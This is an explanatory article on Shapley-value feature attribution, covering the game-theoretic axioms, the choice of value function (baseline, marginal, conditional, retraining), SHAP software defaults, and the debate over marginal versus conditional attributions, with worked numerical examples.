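# Choosing the value function in Shapley feature attribution, and whether game theory justifies the choice

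## What is a Shapley attribution, and what must be chosen to compute one?

A Shapley attribution divides one output of a predictive model among the model's inputs. It uses a sharing rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group might share what its members produce together. Its best-known form in machine learning is SHAP, a method and software package from 2017. Shapley's rule applies to a game, and a trained model does not define one, so whoever computes the attribution has to construct it. Different constructions can give different numbers for the same prediction.

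Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of n input values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a number, the prediction f(x). Each position in the list is a feature, such as a person's age or sex. A feature attribution gives each feature a number, its share in the prediction for one input. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) begins with a passenger on the Titanic. The model puts her chance of survival at 67%, against a starting figure of 32%. In the attribution, the rise comes from her being female. Her third-class ticket lowers the figure, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

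### Games and the Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. Game theorists usually call v the characteristic function, and they set v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Acharya and de Raaij (2026), uses taxi fares as an example. Three students leave Harvard Square for three destinations, and separate taxis would cost them $10, $15 and $8. If the second and third share a taxi, they pay $17 instead of $23, so their coalition's value is the $6 they save. The value of any other coalition likewise depends on what its shared ride would cost.

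Shapley's rule pays each player its average marginal contribution. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the value changes when i joins. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time. Write down what each adds on entering, do this for all n! possible orders, and average. Grouping together the orders in which the same players come before i gives the usual formula:

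φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players enter in random order. The members of S can enter before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can enter after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the product counts the orders in which exactly S precedes i. With three players, the weights are 2/6 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other two players alone, and 2/6 for joining both. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

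Acharya and de Raaij point out that averaging over orders makes every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, so a player's effect on very small and very large coalitions still counts toward the average. If every subset were equally likely instead, those coalitions would count for little in a large game, because nearly all subsets contain about half the players.

In a game small enough to compute by hand, three players have values v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2 and v(3) = 0 on their own. The pairs have values v(12) = 10, v(13) = 4 and v(23) = 2, and all three players together have value v(123) = 10.

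| Order of entry | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **4** | **0** |

The weighted formula gives the same answer. For player 1 it reads (2/6)·4 + (1/6)·8 + (1/6)·4 + (2/6)·8 = 6.

### The axioms and why they leave one answer

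Shapley did not start from the average. In *A value for n-person games*, the 1953 paper, Shapley wanted to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, wrote down properties that such a number ought to have, and proved that only one rule has them all. The modern list has four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N). In the example, 6 + 4 + 0 = 10.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares. Players 1 and 2 are not interchangeable in the example, since alone they are worth 4 and 2. Raise v(2) and v(23) to 4 and they become so, and each then gets 5.
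- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets 0. Player 3 is one.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the sum is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Shapley's own list had three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and null players. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) presents that version with a full proof.

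Three axioms are enough to determine each player's share in a simple kind of game, in which every coalition that contains all of a fixed coalition D has the value c and every other coalition has the value 0. Players outside D are null players, so they get nothing. Players in D are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to c. Each member of D therefore gets c divided by the number of players in D.

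Every other game is a sum of simple games like these, in exactly one way. It takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to describe a game, one per non-empty coalition, and each of those coalitions has one simple game, so it is enough to show that no simple game is a combination of the others. Suppose some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, came to zero for every coalition. Let D be a smallest coalition whose game has a nonzero coefficient. No other game in the combination gives D any value, so the combined value of D is that coefficient, which contradicts its being zero. The simple games therefore form a basis for all games, and additivity fixes each player's share in any game as the sum of its shares in the simple games that make it up.

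The worked example splits into three pieces. One is worth 4 to any coalition containing player 1, another is worth 2 to any coalition containing player 2, and the last is worth 4 to any coalition containing both, which is the surplus the two produce together, 10 − 4 − 2. Player 1 gets 4 plus half the surplus, which is 6, and player 2 gets 2 plus the other half, which is 4. The proof must also show the converse, that the averaging formula satisfies the axioms. Efficiency holds because the amounts the players add in any single order telescope to v(N) − v(∅), and the other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

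Each of the four axioms is needed to single out the Shapley value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that for any two of symmetry, null player and additivity, another division of the total satisfies those two but breaks the third. In the example, an equal three-way split gives the null player 3⅓, which breaks only the null player axiom. Giving each player what it adds in the single order 1, 2, 3 yields 4, 6 and 0, and breaks only symmetry. An equal split among the players who are not null yields 5, 5 and 0, and breaks only additivity. If the total did not have to be 10, twice the Shapley value would satisfy the other three axioms.

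Other lists of axioms lead to the same rule. Young showed in 1985 that strong monotonicity can replace additivity and the null player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its share in the first game is no smaller. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also states this result.

The axioms are stated for all possible games, but an analyst with one prediction to explain has only one game, v. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the answer for v even if they are imposed only on the subgames of v, in which only some of the players take part, and on the games made by adding and subtracting those subgames.

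### From games to predictions

Statisticians used Shapley attribution before anyone applied it to single predictions. Kumar and colleagues trace it to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who used it to measure predictor importance in linear regression. In that setting, v(S) is R², the share of the variance explained by a regression using only the predictors in S. The resulting attributions describe a regression over a whole dataset, not an individual case.

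Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the Shapley value to explain individual predictions. The general-purpose methods they knew of hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. They showed how this can fail with the expression (1 OR 1). If either 1 is hidden, the result is still 1, so these methods treat both inputs as irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of inputs. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected result is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1. The Shapley value splits this gain of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

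To reach this result, they broke the change in the prediction into interactions, one for each subset of features (the same pieces as in the uniqueness proof above). They shared each interaction equally among the features in it, and only afterwards proved that the totals are the Shapley values of a game. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, they also gave an approximation that samples random orders.

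The same two authors published a further version in 2014, and Lundberg and Lee built SHAP partly on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a constant plus one number per feature. They then proved that, once you choose how to represent absent features, the Shapley values are the only explanation of this form that satisfies three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, features missing from the input get zero, and a form of monotonicity holds. They also introduced Kernel SHAP, which recovers the Shapley values from a weighted linear regression and needs fewer model runs than sampling feature orders does.

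### What the formula leaves open

The uniqueness theorem takes the value function v as given. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they study, and how they summarise each feature's effect. A designer can combine these choices freely but must make all three to specify a method. For Shapley attributions, the choices are a value function, a quantity to explain and an allocation rule, which turns the values of all the coalitions into one number per feature.

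For example, let f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 and f does not depend on a third feature x₃. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), with prediction 10. If absent features are set to 0, the result is the three-player game above, and the attributions are 6, 4 and 0.

One can also explain a quantity other than that score. Suppose a bank approves an application when the score reaches 3, and we want to explain an approval. Let v(S) be 1 if the score reaches 3 with the features in S, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 alone brings the score to 3 and feature 2 alone does not, so feature 1 gets all the credit. If the threshold were 9, approval would require both features, and each would get half the credit. With a classifier, one can explain the probability of any class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually explained the predicted class, but they remark that the Titanic example could just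 as well have explained "survival = no". Other methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues explain the model's error instead of its output.

The allocation rule is a choice too, since other rules exist, although only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value also discards information, because it reduces the seven numbers that describe a three-player game to three. For example, a game with v(1) = 6, v(2) = 4, v(12) = 10 and a null third player has no joint surplus, yet its Shapley values are again 6, 4 and 0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this loss in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They trace it to the rule's linearity and propose nonlinear rules that keep the other axioms.

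The taxi analogy does not extend to the value function. Two students who share a car pay a definite fare whether or not the third comes along, but a trained model normally needs all its inputs before it returns anything. In the small model, the value of the full coalition is f(1, 1, 1) = 10. But v(1) would have to be the output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ has no value, and the formula then reads 4 + 2x₂ + 4x₂, which is not a number until someone chooses x₂. With ten features there are 1,024 coalitions, and the model determines the value of only the full one. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so SHAP replaces the missing output with an expected prediction. Fitting a new model on each subset of features, as in the regression work, gives a number for every coalition, but those numbers come from many different models.

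In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Current papers still have to state which one they use. For example, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) draws values for the absent features from background data without regard to the known ones, and notes that other treatments would also work.

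The same prediction from the small model gets different attributions if absent features are handled differently. We can still explain the score with the Shapley value, but average absent features over 0 and 1 as equally likely, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did, instead of setting them to 0. The expected score is then 4 with no feature known, 7 with the first, 6 with the second and 10 with both. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the value of the empty coalition, which is now 4 instead of 0, so they total 10 − 4 = 6. Feature 1 gets 3.5 and feature 2 gets 2.5, compared with 6 and 4 before.

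## How can a model be evaluated when only some features are known?

Most value functions keep the trained model as it is and fill in the absent features. The analyst holds the known features at the values of the explained input, draws values for the absent ones from some distribution, runs the model on the completed inputs and averages the predictions. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, cover the common cases with one formula:

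v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xₐ) ], where Xₐ follows r(Xₐ | xₛ)

Here xₛ is the values of the features in S from the input being explained, and Xₐ is the values filled in for the absent features. The reference distribution r may or may not depend on the known values. Choosing a value function of this kind means choosing r.

The following example shows how much the choice matters. Two binary features are each 1 in half of all cases and agree in 90% of them. The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) therefore make up 45% of the data each, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) make up 5% each. The model is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model predicts 1.

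### Filling in the absent features

The baseline value function takes the absent values from one reference input x′:

v(S) = f(xₛ, x′ₐ)

Replacing unknown features with their values in a baseline x′ needs no data and only one model run per coalition, but the attributions depend on x′. With x′ = (0, 0), a coalition has the value 1 if it contains feature 1 and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 gets all the credit. With x′ = (1, 1), every coalition has the value 1 and both features get 0. A feature whose value equals its baseline value always gets 0, because adding it to a coalition changes nothing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests using a refused loan applicant's own age in the baseline, so that the attribution falls only on things the applicant can change.

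The marginal value function draws the absent values from background data, without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xₐ) ], where Xₐ follows p(Xₐ)

In practice, the analyst overwrites each background row with the known values, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. Because the Shapley value is additive, this gives the same attributions as using each row as a baseline and averaging the attributions. In the example, rows with x₁ = 0 give attributions of (1, 0) and rows with x₁ = 1 give (0, 0). Each kind makes up half the data, so the average is (0.5, 0). The method assumes that the model gives sensible outputs on the mixed inputs, some of which may be rare. Half of the inputs evaluated for v({1}) are (1, 0), a combination that makes up 5% of the data.

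A variant draws each absent feature separately, so that the values may come from different rows:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xₐ) ], where Xₐ follows the product of the p(Xᵢ) over the absent features i

This product of marginals also breaks the correlations among the absent features, which the marginal value function keeps. This makes no difference for a model that uses one feature, but it does for f(x) = x₁x₂. When no feature is known, the marginal value is 0.45, the share of rows in which both features are 1, while the product of marginals gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each feature's attribution is then 0.275 with the marginal value function and 0.375 with the product of marginals. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same model, with features that always agree, to distinguish the marginal value function from Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 method that draws absent features from the product of marginals.

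Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws each absent feature uniformly from its possible values, however common they are:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xₐ) ], where each absent Xᵢ is uniform over its range

The uniform value function requires only a list of each feature's possible values or a range. For continuous features, the extreme values set the range, as Covert and colleagues note, so a single outlier can shift every attribution. In the example, uniform draws match the data because each feature equals 1 in half of cases. If x₁ equaled 1 in only a tenth of cases, feature 1 would get an attribution of 0.9 under the marginal value function but still 0.5 under the uniform one.

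The conditional value function draws the absent features only from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way. In the example, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the coalition {2} has the value 0.9 even though the model never uses x₂. For each coalition, the analyst needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, and usually has to estimate it.

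### Training a model for each coalition

Retraining replaces the model instead of filling in its inputs:

v(S) = fₛ(xₛ), where fₛ is a model trained on the features in S alone

Retraining a model on each subset of the n features requires the original training data with labels, and 2ⁿ models. If every model, including f, predicts the true average label given its features, retraining and the conditional value function give the same values, because averaging f over the cases that share xₛ gives the average label in those cases, which is what the retrained model fₛ predicts.

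Real models fall short of that ideal, and retraining can then describe the data better than it describes f. Suppose the label is x₂, and f(x) = x₁ is a poor model of it. A model trained on feature 1 alone predicts 0.9 for the explained input, and one trained on feature 2 alone predicts 1. The empty coalition has value 0.5, and the full coalition has value 1, which is f's own prediction. The attributions are then 0.2 for feature 1 and 0.3 for feature 2, so feature 2 gets the larger share even though f ignores it.

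The table gives every coalition's value for the original example. The retraining row assumes that the label is x₁ and that each model predicts the average label.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
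| Uniform | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3, 0.2 |

Two features can enter in only two orders, so each feature's credit is the average of two contributions. Under the conditional value function, feature 1 adds 0.5 if it enters first and 0.1 if it enters second, for an average of 0.3. Feature 2 adds 0.4 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, for an average of 0.2. The split depends on how closely the features are related, and if they agreed in every case, each would get 0.25. Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model ignores should get any credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

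### When the value functions coincide

If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the absent ones, so the marginal value function, the product of marginals and the conditional value function all draw the absent values from the same distribution. In the example, the features would be independent if they agreed in 50% of cases instead of 90%, and the conditional attributions would then be 0.5 and 0. Uniform draws also give the same result if every value of each feature is equally common.

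Sarpong and Commey overstate the difference between the marginal and conditional value functions in writing that the two agree only when the features are independent, and that their Shapley values differ in all other cases. If a model uses only a third feature, which is independent of the first two, both functions give the same values however closely the first two are related. The Shapley values can also match when the value functions differ. For f(x) = x₁x₂ in the example, each feature alone has the value 0.5 under the marginal value function and 0.9 under the conditional one. Under both functions, the value is 0.45 with no features known and 1 with both known, and the features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.275.

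For a linear model, the marginal attribution of feature i is its coefficient times (xᵢ − the average of feature i), because adding the feature to any coalition replaces its average in the background data with its actual value. The product of marginals and a single baseline with every feature at its average both give the same attribution. In the example, this is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any baseline, even the baseline value function is close to a conditional one under some artificial distribution. One such distribution has each feature independently take its baseline value with probability 1 − ε and its explained value with probability ε. When ε is small, knowing the features in S still leaves all the others almost certainly at the baseline. As ε shrinks, the conditional attributions approach the baseline ones.

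### Estimating the conditional value function

With a few discrete features and plenty of data, one can average the model's predictions over the rows that match the explained input on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into a procedure for computing Shapley values. It starts with the average prediction over the whole dataset, then adds the features in some order. Each time, it deletes the rows that differ from the explained input on the new feature and credits that feature with the change in the average. Averaging each feature's credits over all orders gives its Shapley value.

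The procedure fails with continuous features because rows rarely match exactly. Suppose no other row in the data shares a feature value with the explained input. Fixing the first feature then leaves only the explained input itself, so that feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the later features get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same share, regardless of the model.

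Sundararajan and Najmi tried the procedure on a linear model of diabetes progression, with ten features and data from 442 patients. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. They then counted a row as matching if it lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained value. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the two widths gave different results, and it was unclear how much smoothing to use.

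Other estimators make stronger assumptions about the data. One fits a distribution to the features, such as a multivariate Gaussian, and draws the absent values from it given the known ones. The R package shapr, following work by Aas and colleagues, extends Kernel SHAP to dependent features. Another approach trains a surrogate model that receives inputs with some features masked and learns to predict f's output on the complete inputs. This works in principle because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimises average squared error.

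However, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a surrogate with the lowest possible error on a finite dataset reproduces the average over matching rows. A very flexible surrogate can therefore bring back the equal shares, though Yeh and colleagues note that strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, may prevent this.

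Sampling from an estimated distribution avoids training a surrogate, but Yeh and colleagues estimate that it needs around 10 to 100 model runs per coalition, while most other value functions need only one. Chau and colleagues add that samples drawn to explain one input can't be reused for another, because the known values differ. For kernel methods, a class of models built on measures of similarity between inputs, they avoid sampling by estimating the expectation directly.

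### One theorem, many methods

Sundararajan and Najmi note that researchers justify Shapley attributions by citing the uniqueness theorem, yet the literature contains many Shapley attributions that disagree with each other. The methods they list include ones that retrain the model on each subset of features, ones that average over uniform, product and conditional distributions, and ones that use a baseline. They argue that, given this variety, the uniqueness result is not a meaningful reason to prefer any one method.

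The theorem remains true because it takes v as given. Each row of the table above contains the unique Shapley value of its own game.

Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating axioms about the model f instead of the game v. One axiom requires that a feature's attribution stay the same when its units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They prove that only the baseline method satisfies all of their axioms. But this result assumes that a baseline has already been chosen, so in the example it is consistent with both (1, 0) and (0, 0).

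Even after the baseline is fixed, continuous features leave a choice of how to move from the baseline to the input. The baseline value function switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two on f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). Baseline Shapley splits the prediction of 216 into 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂, while Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. If one cuts each feature's change into many small steps and treats every step as a player, the baseline Shapley attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients.

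### Other ways to remove a feature

The value functions above belong to a wider family used in removal-based explanations, Covert and colleagues' term for methods that measure a feature's influence by removing features from a model. They require the function that represents removal, F(x, S), to give the same result whatever the values of the absent features in x, and to equal f(x) when no feature is absent.

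Many of the other removal methods come from image recognition. Replacing pixels with black or grey is a baseline. Some methods fill in the missing region with a generative model, which is a way of sampling from a conditional distribution. Others blur the region, which doesn't meet the definition of removal because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. INVASE uses a model trained with some features missing. The model learns to treat a zero as a sign of missing data, whereas an ordinary model would treat it as an actual value.

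LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, also fails the definition on tabular data. It replaces an absent discrete feature with a random value that differs from the original. In the two-feature example, removing x₁ = 1 would always produce x₁ = 0, so the replacement reveals the value it should hide.

Not every removal-based method uses the Shapley value. Occlusion, for instance, sets one feature at a time to zero, so it shares the weakness that Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed with (1 OR 1). Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by combining the choices that existing methods make.

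### What SHAP software computes

Although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, their software mostly computes marginal or baseline attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, its main interface takes a model and a masker, the component that replaces absent features. The Independent masker fills in absent features from background data, which gives the marginal value function. By default, this masker keeps at most 100 background rows and subsamples larger datasets. In the two-feature example, the share of ones in 100 random rows has a standard deviation of 0.05, and feature 1's attribution varies by the same amount. Since version 0.52.0, the software has logged a message when it subsamples, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

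The Kernel SHAP routine computes baseline attributions if the user supplies one row of background data, and marginal attributions if the user supplies many. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests saving time by using a single reference value or summarising the data by cluster centres, which can also change the value function. Since version 0.47.0, the routine has by default selected the top ten features and assigned zero to the rest.

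According to SHAP's documentation, the Impute masker provides conditional attributions for linear models. The Partition masker uses background data, but it groups correlated features and restricts which coalitions can form. This also changes the allocation rule, so the results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

For models built from decision trees, SHAP by default computes marginal attributions if the user supplies background data and otherwise uses a "tree path dependent" method. At a split on a known feature, this method takes the branch that matches the explained input. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Another Python package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user selects the marginal one.

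Covert and colleagues describe the method as a rough approximation to the conditional value function. The quality of the approximation depends on the tree's structure, so two trees that make the same prediction for every input can have different attributions. In the two-feature example, a tree that splits only on x₁ gives v({2}) = 0.5, which leads to the marginal attributions, 0.5 and 0. A second tree could split on x₂ first and then on x₁ in each branch, and still return x₁ for every input. When only x₂ is known, the method follows the branch for x₂ = 1, where 90% of the training cases have x₁ = 1. This gives v({2}) = 0.9, which leads to the conditional attributions, 0.3 and 0.2.

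## Should missing features follow their marginal or conditional distribution?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, then approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute, by assuming that features are independent. On this view, any difference between the two when features are dependent is an error that a better estimator would remove. Other researchers think SHAP values should be defined with the marginal value function.

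In the two-feature example from the previous section, where the model is f(x) = x₁, the attributions are 0.5 and 0 with the marginal value function but 0.3 and 0.2 with the conditional one. Suppose each case is a day, x₁ records whether the day was warm, and x₂ records whether it fell in the summer half of the year. The model predicts high demand for rental bikes on warm days and low demand on cold ones. Should the season get any credit for the prediction on a warm summer day, when the model uses only the temperature?

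### Setting an input as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that missing features should follow their marginal distribution. They start from the difference between observing a value and setting it, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized in his theory of causality. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if someone set X to x. The two can differ when X is associated with other things that affect Y.

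Suppose that three features share a hidden cause and that all three affect Y. Observing X₁ = x₁ changes what we expect of X₂ and X₃, so E[Y | X₁ = x₁] mixes the effect of X₁ with theirs. Setting X₁ leaves the other two as they were:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = the average of E[Y | x₁, X₂, X₃], where (X₂, X₃) follows p(X₂, X₃)

X₂ and X₃ keep their dependence on each other but lose their dependence on X₁.

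Janzing and colleagues then apply this to a computer program. They separate the real-world quantity, such as the actual season, from the model's input, which is the number in the season field. The two are normally equal because someone copies the real value into the field, but they have different effects. The actual season affects the actual temperature, while the number in the season field can affect only the program's output. If we overwrite that number, the weather stays the same, and so does the number in the temperature field.

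The marginal value function follows from this. Set the inputs in a coalition S to their explained values. The other inputs still copy real-world quantities that nobody has touched, so they follow their usual joint distribution:

E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, Xₐ) ], where Xₐ follows p(Xₐ)

The derivation's only causal assumption is that a program's inputs cause its output, so it doesn't require knowing how the real-world quantities affect one another. It also favours the marginal value function over the product of marginals, because the untouched inputs keep their dependence on each other.

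In the bike example, writing "summer" in the season field leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the season gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues use the same model, with features that always agree, to object that the conditional value function credits the unused feature. They point out that this doesn't break the null player axiom, because the axiom is about the game v, and in the conditional game, adding the unused feature to the empty coalition changes the value. But they think an explanation of f should give zero to any feature f does not depend on.

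If they are right, more accurate estimates of the conditional expectation make SHAP worse. They say this explicitly about earlier work that tried to improve Kernel SHAP for dependent features.

### What a feature's value reveals

That earlier work is *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), which treats v(S) as an estimate of the model's prediction for this case, made by someone who knows only the features in S. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation. Someone who knows only that it is summer should expect an output of 0.9 from the bike model, since 90% of summer days are warm. The marginal value function gives 0.5, as if the person had learned nothing about the weather. It also runs the model on mismatched inputs, some of which may never occur.

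Choosing between the marginal and conditional distributions can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features summarising a year of customers' account balances and transactions, and sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, their conditional estimates showed one group raising the predicted probability of default more than any other. Kernel SHAP, which uses the marginal distribution, showed the same group lowering it the most. The two methods gave similar attributions for two features that were almost independent of all the others.

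Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional value function by comparing models. If the season and the temperature always matched, a model that used only the season would make the same prediction as the original on every real day. For a warm summer day, the marginal attributions to temperature and season would be (0.5, 0) for the original and (0, 0.5) for the other model, while the conditional ones would be (0.25, 0.25) for both. Frye and colleagues say that conditional attributions reflect the information in a feature, while marginal ones reflect whether the feature appears in the model's formula.

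They argue that this matters when a model's owner wants to hide what the model depends on. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, yet the average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for the two networks.

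Both results are informative. The marginal attribution of zero is accurate for an auditor who wants to know whether changing the entry for sex would change the output. It would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network now treats men and women differently from before, because almost all the predictions are the same. An auditor can't learn from a conditional attribution how the network came to favour one group, because sex can receive credit whether the network uses it directly or uses something correlated with it, such as occupation.

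Kumar and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate and cite supporters of both positions. Adler and colleagues want to detect indirect influence because doing so can expose proxies, such as the neighbourhoods lenders used to discriminate by race. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it alone has no effect on the output.

### Which features count as players

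When features the model doesn't use can receive credit, the analyst has to decide which of them to include. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes the conditional attributions of all the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

If the bike example has a third feature that exactly copies the season, such as a second calendar column, any coalition that includes the temperature has the value 1, and any other coalition that includes a calendar column has the value 0.9. The temperature adds 0.5 if it enters first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0.1 otherwise, so its conditional attribution falls from 0.3 to about 0.23. The two calendar columns get about 0.13 each, which together is more than the temperature gets, although the model uses neither and the extra column contains no new information. The marginal attributions are still 0.5 for the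 temperature and 0 for the rest.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in data from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional attributions for these four features and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index received credit because it is correlated with the four features, and their importance fell. Chen and colleagues say this could help find hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but they note that an analyst could also check the correlations directly.

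### Experiments that cannot settle the question

Each side has tested its preferred value function against "true" attributions, but the two sides defined these differently. Aas and colleagues simulated data for which they could compute conditional Shapley values accurately, and treated those values as correct. In one test with ten dependent features, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best estimator.

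Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the marginal attribution. In one experiment, they fitted 1,000 linear models to smartphone sensor data, each using three randomly chosen measurements to predict a fourth. SHAP's marginal attributions were closer to this standard than shapr's conditional ones.

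A formula from Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes it clear that the two teams measured the same gap. Take a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂, and two features that each have mean 0 and variance 1 and whose correlation is ρ. If the expected value of each feature is ρ times the other, the conditional attribution of feature 1 is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal attribution. Janzing and colleagues count the second term as the error of the conditional method, and Aas and colleagues count it, with the opposite sign, as the error of the marginal method. In the bike example, with features rescaled to this form, β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 0, ρ is 0.8 and both features equal 1. The second term is then −0.2, so a credit of 0.2 moves from the temperature to the season. These experiments can show how accurately an estimator computes its intended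 quantity, but not which quantity to compute.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues tried to resolve this by judging attributions on tasks people might use them for. They use two cases to argue that marginal attributions are "true to the model", conditional ones are "true to the data", and which is better depends on the application.

In the first, a bank uses a model to refuse loans, and applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages in each order and measured the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

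The marginal ranking was bound to do well in this test. The log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal attribution is the change in log-odds when that feature is set to its average. Chen and colleagues make the same point. The test still shows that an applicant who followed the conditional ranking would waste effort on features that the model barely uses. It doesn't show that applicants could make these changes in practice, or that making them would reduce their actual risk of default.

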